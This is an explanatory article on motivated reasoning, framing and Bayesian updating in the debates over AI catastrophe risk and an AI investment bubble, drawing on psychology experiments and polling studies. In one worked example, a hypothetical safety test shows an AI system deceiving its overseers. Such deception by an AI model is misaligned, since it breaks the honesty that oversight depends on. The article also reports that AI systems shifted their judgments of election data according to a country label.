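# Motivated reasoning and framing effects in the debates about AI risk and an AI bubble

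## What motivated reasoning and framing are, and the two debates in question

Motivated reasoning is largely unconscious reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to be true. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by the way a matter is presented. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with questions about politics, health and money. Accusations of both also appear in the public debates over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and whether investors have paid too much for it. People on every side have careers, savings or reputations that depend on the answer, and their opponents often point this out. People tend to use both terms loosely, but whether an accusation holds in a given case depends on what the terms mean.

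### Motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that people can have when they consider a question. An accuracy goal is to reach the right answer, whatever it is, while a directional goal is to reach a particular answer. Both influence which memories, rules and arguments come to mind. Accuracy goals lead people to use the methods they think most appropriate, whereas directional goals lead them to use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want.

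Researchers create an accuracy goal by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to justify their verdict to others were less influenced by the evidence they saw first. People who learned they would have to justify their verdict only after seeing the evidence judged no better than the rest, so the goal seems to change how people take information in. An accuracy goal does not always improve judgment, though. In a later experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant details than others were, apparently because they thought harder about everything.

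According to Kunda, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias lies in how they search for material to support it. A student who wants to believe in future academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures, and does not notice that the same memory could also support the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this. Because people need a respectable case, they often give up the conclusion they want when the evidence against it is strong enough.

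Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion, so being sincere is no defence against the charge. An executive who privately expects a crash but tells investors otherwise is lying, and so is a campaigner who raises money by warning of a danger they don't believe in. An executive who has gone through the order book many times, always looking for good news, and who sincerely expects growth may be engaging in motivated reasoning.

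Motivated reasoning also differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, judge and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is one cause of confirmation bias, but the bias can also support beliefs people wish were false. Someone who expects and dreads an AI catastrophe may still collect only bad news because it fits what they already think. People can also make mistakes without any motive. A forecaster who misplaces a decimal point would have done so whichever answer it favoured, and a faulty method that many people share can skew all their results in the same direction. These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as an effect of prior beliefs.

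Later research has narrowed the term. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reserve it for cases in which a directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate. That goal may be money or comfort, but they think the best candidate for predicting the strength of the bias is how much the belief matters to a person's identity. Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence so as to stay in good standing with one's group or preserve one's view of oneself. Bias can affect how people recall evidence, choose what to read and rate what they have read, and the evidence for it is clearest in ratings. The average effect on memory is small, and people sometimes study opposing arguments closely to rebut them, so knowing those arguments well does not necessarily make someone open-minded.

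### Framing

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines a frame as a person's conception of the options, their possible outcomes and how likely each outcome is. Its best-known experiment shows how far wording alone can shift a choice. Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other read descriptions in terms of deaths.

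| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people live: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The programmes are the same in both rows, since if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. But support for the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points when the outcomes were described as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less to how good the outcome feels, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also adds a little less to how bad the outcome feels, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. People therefore choose the sure programme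 when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. University faculty and physicians showed the same pattern.

Logically equivalent wordings of this sort are called equivalence frames. Emphasis frames instead stress some aspects of an issue over others, such as by presenting AI as progress or as a threat. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames.

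Most framing studies of AI also use emphasis frames. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave German readers a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than physicians did. One version stressed the benefits, and the other stressed uncertainty, harm and who would be accountable. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, showed Americans tweets that framed AI image generators in different ways. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested metaphors, values and issue frames in a project with 8,255 people. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with an equivalence frame, in which an AI's advice came with either an "80% probability of success" or a "20% probability of failure".

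The distinction affects what a result can prove. A person who accepts advice with an 80% chance of success but rejects the same advice with a 20% chance of failure looks inconsistent. But someone who has read about a chatbot's benefits and someone who has read about its harms have learned different things, and may reasonably form different opinions. Even equivalent wordings can convey different information. Brugman notes that a speaker who mentions the two thirds of voters in favour of a policy, rather than the third against it, hints at their own position.

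### Priors and Bayes factors

Reasonable people can also draw different conclusions from the very same report, because they start from different places. A prior is how probable a person holds a claim to be before seeing a given piece of evidence. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them uses odds:

new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

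Suppose the claim is "AI will cause a catastrophe this century" and the evidence is a safety test in which an AI system deceives its overseers. Suppose also that this result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 25%. Ben starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both have followed the rule correctly and agree about the strength of the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50.

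Motives could affect this calculation through the Bayes factor. If Ann disliked the claim and persuaded herself that the test meant nothing, she would use a factor of one and stay at 10%. Someone who hears only the final figure cannot tell whether this has happened, because a person who says 25% may have started at 10% and given the test its full weight, or started at 25% and dismissed it.

Frames and priors can also work together. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI systems identical election data under different country labels. The systems already rated fraud as more likely in Venezuela, and they more often concluded that someone had manipulated the vote when the data was labeled Venezuela than when it was labeled United States. The label was a frame, and much of its effect seems to have come from changing which prior applied. Because Yang tested AI systems,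 the result illustrates how frames and priors can interact but is not evidence about people.

### The two debates

The debate about danger is over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The most extreme possibility is extinction risk, the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, take that chance seriously. Others, including Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, put present harms first. These are harms from AI already in use, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A national-security camp worries about terrorists with powerful AI, or about China overtaking the United States. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects people to notice any existential danger early enough to change course, and the investor Reid Hoffman has argued for speeding the technology up. These positions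 can overlap, since a person can both fear extinction and object to biased software. In *AI Risks* (2023), which maps most of these positions, Schneier and Sanders call people who warn of extinction "doomsayers", critics of present harms "reformers" and the national-security camp "warriors". These labels are also emphasis frames, and Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers.

The investment debate is about whether spending on AI exceeds what it can earn. In an AI bubble, AI assets cost more than their plausible future earnings justify, though many people use the word for any boom that might end badly. *四方激辩* (老孙荐读, 2026), a Chinese commentary, sorts the parties into four camps. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, sees a textbook bubble. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, sees real demand and no bubble. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sam Altman of OpenAI see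 a useful bubble that will leave infrastructure and skills behind, as the railway and internet booms did. Others think the bubble is already deflating, as in the CBS News headline *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* Stringham (2026), who helps companies put AI to use, takes a middle position in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, comparing AI with the internet of 1996, parts of which were wildly overvalued while others were undervalued.

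### Why both debates leave room for bias

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They came from rival schools, Kahneman's focused on errors of judgement and Klein's on the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The expert's surroundings must offer cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a trader with a hunch about a single share or someone making a long-range political forecast does not. Intuition can still be trustworthy when outcomes are uncertain, since a poker player cannot know the next card but can learn which bets tend to pay.

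Forecasts of an AI catastrophe do badly by this standard. Nobody has had practice in predicting such events, and a year without one is only weak evidence, since it fits both a small risk and a large one that lies further off. Forecasts about the bubble can be checked, but only late. Share prices move every day, but a rising price does not show whether the earnings will come, so an early warning looks the same as a mistaken one until the crash happens or fails to. Ma's *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (2026) covers Wall Street's debate in October 2026 over whether the latest warnings were correct or one more false alarm.

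Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. A boom may have a milder version of this problem, since investors who expect prices to rise will buy, and their buying raises prices.

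Expertise in one task does not help much with a neighbouring one. In Kahneman and Klein's example, a financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. By the same reasoning, an expert at building AI systems may have no special skill at forecasting what those systems will do to society. Experts may not notice where their skill ends, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. These limits apply to intuitive judgments. When an expert sets out an explicit argument, others can check its steps, whatever the expert's record.

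The evidence in both debates is ambiguous, and Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems to be most common where information is open to interpretation. Schneier and Sanders see a sign that a pause is unrealistic in the fact that many researchers who warn of extinction keep building AI at full speed. A less friendly reader might conclude that the researchers don't believe their own warnings. In the investment debate, two investors described in EconoTimes' *AI investors differ on whether spending will pay off* chose different facts, and both could be right about them. One pointed to strong demand for computing power, and the other to long-term borrowers that would struggle if the price of computing power fell.

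Finally, people in these debates can have a personal stake in the answer. At a Hong Kong summit in November 2026, heads of asset managers such as Pimco and Bain Capital warned of excess in AI finance, while executives of the big investment banks, which earn fees from arranging deals, stayed optimistic, according to 金融界's *华尔街巨头激辩AI泡沫，融资热潮暗藏多重风险！* (2026). Motivated reasoning would produce a split like this, partly along lines of business, but people in different businesses also see different evidence. High stakes don't always distort judgment. An investor who has not yet bought anything, and who will lose money by misjudging the market in either direction, has good reason to want the truth. After buying AI shares, the same investor would find it much more pleasant to conclude that there is no bubble.

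## Telling motivated reasoning from different starting beliefs

A match between someone's interests and opinions is weak evidence of motivated reasoning until one knows which came first. An investor who owns AI shares and dismisses a report predicting a crash may be swayed by the investment, but may also have bought the shares because they already believed in the boom. Someone with the same belief and no shares might have dismissed the report too. The same problem arises in the debate about AI's dangers, because people who find AI alarming have a reason to take jobs in AI safety, and people who find it promising have a reason to take jobs building it.

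### How unbiased readers come to distrust opposite sources

Suppose a source reports that AI is dangerous. There is a 50% chance that the source is reliable and always reports the truth, and a 50% chance that it reports at random, as if by tossing a coin. Before the report, one reader put the chance of danger at 90% and another put it at 10%. Neither wants a particular answer to be true.

The first reader thinks a reliable source had a 90% chance of reporting danger, and an unreliable one a 50% chance. The report therefore counts in the source's favour:

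chance that the source is reliable = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.70 = 64%

The second reader thinks a reliable source had only a 10% chance of reporting danger, so the same calculation gives 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or 17%.

Both readers also revise their view of the danger. If AI is dangerous, this report had a 75% chance of appearing, which combines a 50% chance that the source is reliable with a 25% chance that it is unreliable but happens to be right. If AI is not dangerous, the report had a 25% chance of appearing. The Bayes factor is therefore 3 for both readers. The first reader's odds that AI is dangerous rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and the second reader's rise from 1:9 to 1:3.

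| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger, before the report | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of danger, after | 96% | 25% |
| Chance that the source is reliable, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the source is reliable, after | 64% | 17% |

Both readers now think the danger is more likely, but the second also thinks the source is probably worthless. If the source had reported that AI was safe, the first reader would have rated it 17% likely to be reliable and the second 64%. Each would distrust a source that contradicted them, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for bias.

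The distrust also carries over to other subjects. Suppose the same source now reports that AI shares are overpriced, a claim that both readers had given a 50% chance. The first reader moves to 82% and the second only to 58%. Someone who saw only this step might look for a motive, because two people with the same prior gave the same report very different weight.

*Reasoning about climate change* argues that when a report conflicts with much of what a person knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable, though the person may still be wrong. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* models decision makers who update correctly on evidence but start out 96% confident in one of five options. If that option is false, further evidence will eventually change their minds, but this usually takes a long time.

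### Why beliefs alone cannot reveal a motive

The political scientist Andrew Little has proved a stronger result, which he published in 2025 and described in the preprint *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. It concerns people who want to be accurate but also want a particular answer. Every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who has no preferred answer, starts from a different prior, and would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing any piece of evidence.

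A simple version of the mathematics treats the wish as one more number that multiplies the odds:

new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor × pull of the motive

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so we can apply the pull to the prior instead and get the same answer. In the earlier example, the safety test raised Ann's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 25%, and Ben's from 50% to 75%. What a third person, Carl, knows supports 10%, as it does for Ann, but he has spent his career warning of catastrophe and would like to be proved right. If that wish multiplies his odds by nine, Carl gives 50% before the test and 75% after it. His estimates match Ben's and will keep matching them however many tests they both read about.

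Comparing how people with different politics or priors respond to information therefore cannot show whether either group has a motive. Ben's supporters can show that his beliefs follow correctly from a prior of 50%, but this is a limited defence because Carl's beliefs also follow correctly from that prior. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters with directional goals. It finds that voters who want different things believe different things, and that a politician's performance has less effect on what they believe. Strong and differing priors can also produce both patterns.

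The proof applies to one natural model of a motive, in which the pull stays the same throughout. If Carl's wish appeared only halfway through, or if an experimenter could switch it on and off, we could detect his motivated reasoning from his beliefs.

Trust raises a similar problem. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, a draft of an article that *Nature Climate Change* published in 2019, discuss an experiment in which Americans read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message changed the views of Democrats and of Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not of Republicans who knew more. Those Republicans may have been protecting a belief, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists, and an honest person who distrusts a source will give its message little weight. The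 same two explanations are possible when someone dismisses a safety report because an AI company wrote it.

Even someone whose view moves away from a message may not be engaged in motivated reasoning. In another experiment that Druckman and McGrath discuss, Republicans read one of eight messages from former congressmen in favour of government action on climate change, and three of the messages lowered readers' support for it. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposite goals can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker advises.

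Druckman and McGrath conclude that the climate studies provide little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. Distinguishing it from distrust of a messenger matters in practice, because a person who distrusts one messenger may listen to another, while a person with a directional goal will resist every messenger until the goal changes. People without such a goal can still judge badly. In one study that Druckman and McGrath cite, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory misled both liberals and conservatives.

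### Experiments that separate motive from prior

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test can tell motivated reasoning from different starting beliefs only if the experimenter manipulates the motive itself. Researchers have also found ways to hold prior beliefs constant, or to design tasks in which those beliefs should not matter.

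One method is to bring everyone's prior to 50%. In the reliability example, a reader who starts at 50% has no reason to think better or worse of the source after its report, because reliable and unreliable sources were equally likely to give it. Michael Thaler used this fact in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked people to guess a number on a politically charged subject, choosing a guess that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the truth was above or below their guess, and they had to judge which kind of source it was. The message gave them no evidence about this, since both directions had seemed equally likely, yet they trusted messages that favored their own party more, which a difference in priors cannot easily explain.

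Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs separately from what they wanted to be true. In four studies with about 4,000 people, some participants rated the quality of politically relevant research before learning its result, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings served as a benchmark. Prior beliefs and wishes each shifted the second group's ratings away from that benchmark, so some of the bias remained after accounting for priors.

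Another approach is to set a task with a right answer. In 2002, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan did this with a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an odd number and an even number, and the player chooses which to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an odd number on its back. Only the vowel and the even number can break the rule. In a pooled analysis of 228 experiments, 89% of people turned over the vowel, but only about a quarter turned over the even number. Dawson and colleagues gave people personal test results and then asked them to test a rule of the same logical form, which for some of them implied that they would die young. Those people solved the puzzle far more often than people whose rule was harmless or pleasant.

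The correct solution is the same whether or not someone believes the rule, so prior beliefs can't easily explain the difference between the groups. The result also shows that a directional goal can improve reasoning. People for whom the rule was bad news looked for the card that would refute it, as everyone should have done. Similarly, an AI executive who looks for errors in a critical report may find real ones, which count against the report whatever the executive's motive.

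Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how people respond to the same information when it is real and when it is hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less when the information was real, especially if it was unwelcome. Unusual starting beliefs can't easily explain why someone would think a fact would matter if it were true, but barely change their mind on learning that it is true.

The evidence on personal risks is less settled. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports that people revised their estimates of hazards more after good news than after bad, even when the analysis controlled for what they had expected, and that simulated thinkers with no preferences did not show this pattern. Other researchers have got different results from similar simulations. The imbalance also varies between laboratory tasks, and in some, people respond more strongly to bad news.

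### Party loyalty and arguing a case

Another test is to vary the order in which people receive information. Two readers who end up with the same information should reach the same conclusion, whichever part they read first. But if one piece of information creates a motive, it can distort only how a reader interprets what comes after it, so the order can change the conclusion.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, applied this idea to American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. In their first study, people read reasons for or against a proposition and also learned which party's politicians tended to support it. An endorsement from a person's own party affected voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. People also found reasons more persuasive when the reasons agreed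 with what they already thought. Many earlier studies would have counted both results as motivated reasoning. But the endorsements had no more effect when they came before the reasons than after, so Little and Nunnari found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons. People who sincerely believe that their party backs better policies would behave this way too.

In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Across 4,506 judgements, those who learned late ended up 7.1 percentage points more favourable to the proposition if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. That gap alone does not establish biased reading, because writing an argument can bring new points to mind. But the gap was 4.7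 points wider among those who knew their side from the start. Both groups read the same kind of information, so knowing which side they would have to defend seems to have changed how people interpreted it. About half of the extra gap appeared while people were still reading, and their memory for the information differed little.

Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. Company spokespeople and campaigners in the AI debates also argue one side as part of their jobs. But the study's participants were online volunteers with no history on the issue. A professional advocate may know the evidence well enough to resist the effect, or may have chosen the job because the evidence had already convinced them.

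### How people handle unwelcome evidence

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked participants to put their feelings aside and rate the strength of arguments on political issues. People with strong opinions and good political knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments against their side. Judging by the thoughts they listed afterwards, most of the extra thinking went into finding fault. They seldom tried to improve an opposing argument or criticise one for their own side.

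Some extra scrutiny is reasonable, since a surprising claim deserves more checking than a familiar one. Spending nearly all of the extra time on one kind of thought is harder to justify. The final ratings alone would not reveal this, so detecting it requires a record of the thoughts.

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated information more favourably when it suited their politics. The effect averaged about half a standard deviation and was nearly the same size for liberals and conservatives. This is good evidence that partisans judge the same material differently, but weaker evidence that their wishes are the cause, because most of the experiments did not measure what participants already believed.

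Two stronger claims have not held up. The first is the backfire effect, in which a factual correction strengthens the mistaken belief. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported it in 2010 among conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested for it on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 people, and found that people generally moved towards the facts even when the facts were unwelcome to their side. The effect seems to be rare, and perhaps specific to that question about Iraq.

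The second is "motivated numeracy", the idea that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their politics. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that such people were especially likely to misread a table of data on gun control when the correct reading went against their side. Later attempts to replicate the result failed. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a related idea in *Bayesian or biased?* by comparing people's final beliefs with what an unbiased reasoner would have concluded. They found little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse, and the more analytic participants came closer to the unbiased answer. So AI researchers' intelligence is no reason to suspect them of more elaborate self-deception, though it does not make them immune.

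Clear evidence can also overcome loyalty. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied the British "Partygate" scandal over government gatherings during Covid lockdowns. A damaging video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people interviewed before and after its release. Even among supporters of the governing party, those interviewed afterwards rated the government's performance lower. Onishi attributes this to clear evidence of serious misconduct and little doubt about who was responsible.

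### Choosing between competing explanations

A surge in chip orders might mean that customers are paying for AI or that companies are copying one another. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) models how a preference can affect the choice between such explanations.

Suppose an investor gives a 50% chance that AI earnings will justify the spending, then hears that chip orders have surged. Under the "demand" explanation, this news had a 70% chance of appearing if the earnings will come and a 30% chance if they won't. Under the "herd" explanation, those chances are 30% and 80%.

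1. The investor works out how well each explanation fits, meaning how probable it made the news. Demand scores 0.50 (the average of 70% and 30%) and herd scores 0.55.
2. The investor works out what each explanation implies. Under demand, there is now a 70% chance that the earnings will come. Under herd, the chance is 27%.
3. The investor combines the explanations by one of two rules. A Bayesian gives each a weight according to its fit and averages them, which yields 48%. A "best-fit" reasoner keeps only the explanation with the higher score, which is herd, and so believes 27%.
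4. A preference now enters. An investor who owns AI shares gives extra weight to the outcome they want, as if the news had been more likely in that case. With 30% extra weight, demand scores 0.605 and herd scores 0.595.

The demand explanation now scores slightly higher than the herd explanation, so the best-fit reasoner switches to it and puts the chance that the earnings will come at 75%, up from 27%. The Bayesian, with the same preference, moves only from 48% to 54%. Most of the best-fit reasoner's increase comes from the switch, since staying with the herd explanation would have raised the estimate only to 33%. In this example, the switch happens once the extra weight passes 25%. The closer the two explanations are in fit, the smaller the preference needed to cause a switch.

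Qiao tested the model in a laboratory with coloured balls. A computer picked one of two carts and one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a ball. Participants saw its colour and judged how likely the ball was to have come from urn X. The carts represented competing explanations, because the same colour could point to X in one cart and to Y in the other. In one block of tasks, participants earned the same amount whichever urn the computer had picked, and in the other they earned more if it had picked X. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in a person's answers had to come from the payment or from chance.

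More than 60% of participants behaved roughly like Bayesians, about 17% behaved like best-fit reasoners, and the rest hardly changed their beliefs. The payment raised belief in urn X by 1.7 percentage points overall, by 8.4 points among best-fit reasoners and by 0.5 points among Bayesians. The size of the best-fit group is uncertain, since another sorting method put about a third of participants in it, but the effect was larger for that group under both methods. The bias was predicted to grow as the explanations became closer in fit, but this effect was not statistically significant.

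Belief in one favourite story may therefore be a warning sign of motivated reasoning, especially when a rival story explains the facts nearly as well, but it doesn't prove a motive. Qiao notes that putting the same distortion into the prior could produce identical beliefs, which is Little's problem again. The experiment avoids this problem by giving the same people the same tasks with and without the preference. Nobody can run that comparison on an investor or a safety researcher, and the effect of modest sums in a laboratory is weak evidence of how strongly a career would influence someone's beliefs.

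### Questions to ask before calling a belief motivated

Outside the laboratory, a critic can rarely manipulate anyone's motives, but can still look for the kinds of evidence that these experiments use.

- **What did the person believe before they had the stake?** A researcher who was writing about the dangers of AI before any organisation paid for such work has at least one explanation other than salary. The same goes for an investor who praised the technology before buying shares. An earlier belief can have had other motives behind it, such as standing with friends or colleagues, so an old record weakens the charge without refuting it.

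- **Did the belief change when the interest changed?** A change of view soon after someone joins an AI company, or sells their shares in one, is more telling than a view that always suited them. But the new job may also have brought new information. The charge is stronger if others who learned the same things without taking the job did not change their minds.

- **Does the person distrust the source or only the result?** Someone who rejects an AI company's reassuring safety tests because the company ran them should be just as wary of its alarming ones, unless they can give a reason for treating the two differently. A useful exercise is to imagine the same study, with the same method and sample, reaching the opposite conclusion.

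- **How did the person reach the conclusion?** Yang, who studied AI systems, requires more evidence for each stronger claim. Showing that a label changes conclusions takes the same data under two labels. Tracing the change to a prior takes a separate measure of the prior, and calling it motivated reasoning takes a record of the work itself. In human disputes that record might be drafts, abandoned analyses or a forecaster's notes. A telling pattern would be someone who stops checking as soon as the answer is welcome and keeps going when it is not.

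- **Has the person considered a rival explanation that fits about as well?** An enthusiast who reads every chip order as proof of demand, and a sceptic who reads every one as proof of a herd, can both be asked what news would make them switch.

- **Could someone with no stake hold the same view?** If disinterested people with similar knowledge often do, the motive is not needed to explain the belief. It may still be at work, as it was for Carl, but the critic has no evidence of it and would do better to dispute the prior or the evidence directly.

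## Checking whether politics and identity explain public views of AI

Pollsters often report opinions about AI by party. Democrats and Republicans may differ because they are defending their side, but also because they have heard different things about AI, work in different jobs or want different things from government. Even when opinions do not divide by party, people can misjudge evidence about AI because of how they feel about the technology itself.

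### Reading figures about how well AI performs

In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) gave German adults a small table of results and asked which of two systems did better. The first study, with 1,692 participants, was about issuing parking permits. The second, with 2,464, was about approving cars as safe and predicting whether a prisoner would reoffend after early release.

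| Domain | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 348 applicants satisfied, 98 dissatisfied (78% satisfied) | 202 satisfied, 41 dissatisfied (83%) |
| Car safety | 223 test drives without a dangerous incident, 75 with one (75% without) | 107 without, 21 with (84%) |
| Reoffending | 348 forecasts correct, 98 false (78% correct) | 202 correct, 41 false (83%) |

Participants did not see the percentages. The second system is better every time but has fewer successes, so anyone who compares only 348 with 202 will choose wrongly.

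Each participant saw one of four versions of a table. Two versions had neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The other two had the same numbers but compared AI with a conventional option (clerks, ordinary cars or psychiatric experts). AI did better in one of these and worse in the other. The neutral versions show how well people read the figures when they have no opinion about the options.

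Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes to AI before showing participants any tables. They used a standard questionnaire that scores positive attitudes, such as finding AI useful or impressive, separately from negative ones, such as finding it sinister or prone to error. Participants also rated four statements about regulation, but the answers were so weakly related that the main analysis used only one statement, on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

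In the parking study, people chose the correct answer about 20 percentage points more often than those who saw neutral labels when it strongly matched their attitudes, and more than 20 points less often when it strongly conflicted with them. The pattern for self-driving cars was similar. For reoffending, unwelcome figures led to more mistakes, but welcome figures did not significantly improve accuracy. Views on regulation mattered less. They had no clear effect for parking permits and an uncertain effect for self-driving cars, but they lowered accuracy by up to 15 points when the reoffending figures were unwelcome. The bias varied little with age, gender, education or political ideology.

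Participants also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with their attitudes. On average, 52% chose correctly in the parking study, 66% for cars and 61% for reoffending, while random guessing would have given 50%. People who cannot work out the ratio have to guess, and someone who thinks AI is unreliable will naturally guess against it. Suppose 40% of participants ignored the figures, followed their opinion of AI when the labels mentioned it, and guessed at random when the labels were neutral. They would always be right when the figures matched their opinion, always wrong when the figures contradicted it, and right half the time with neutral labels. This would make the whole group's accuracy 20 points higher or lower than with neutral labels, even if nobody wanted a particular answer.

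The study is therefore good evidence that attitudes to AI affect how people read figures about it. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, because the questionnaire mixes feelings about AI with beliefs about how well it works, so prior beliefs that weren't measured separately could explain the result. It also provides little evidence that party politics was responsible for the effect.

### When a politician takes a side

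In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. In October and early November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is recorded beforehand) with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

Voters seemed to care about AI. In the group that read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. But few knew much about AI, and only 24% correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

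The other participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, they predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, they called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants then gave their views on policy and could choose one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

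| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements moved opinions in the expected directions, but none of them made people more willing to act. Having to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing might have put some participants off the petitions, but readers of the pessimistic statement also had to do this and were about as willing to sign as people who had read nothing. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition on the website. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

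The statements mostly affected people who had started out with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. This may be partly because pessimists were already worried about jobs and had less room to become more worried. If people had been protecting a cherished belief, they should have resisted these messages. Neither political ideology nor country made a significant difference. But some groups became more polarised, including people over 65 and people whose work is highly exposed to AI. A follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy preferences.

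Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a central issue. Nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI in the long term, so a party cannot tell which voters to appeal to. Populist parties usually do well with extreme positions, but the public leans towards a moderate position on AI. Mainstream parties cannot easily rely on their usual policies, because warnings about AI did not raise support for redistribution any more than praise of AI did. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but the experiment observed voters, not how parties make decisions.

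The experiment also provides little evidence about party loyalty. It used an invented politician so that participants would not think of a real leader. It therefore tested the effect of arguments about AI, not of learning where one's own party stands. Participants also answered before Donald Trump's second term began, when American parties had said less about AI.

### How beliefs about AI hang together

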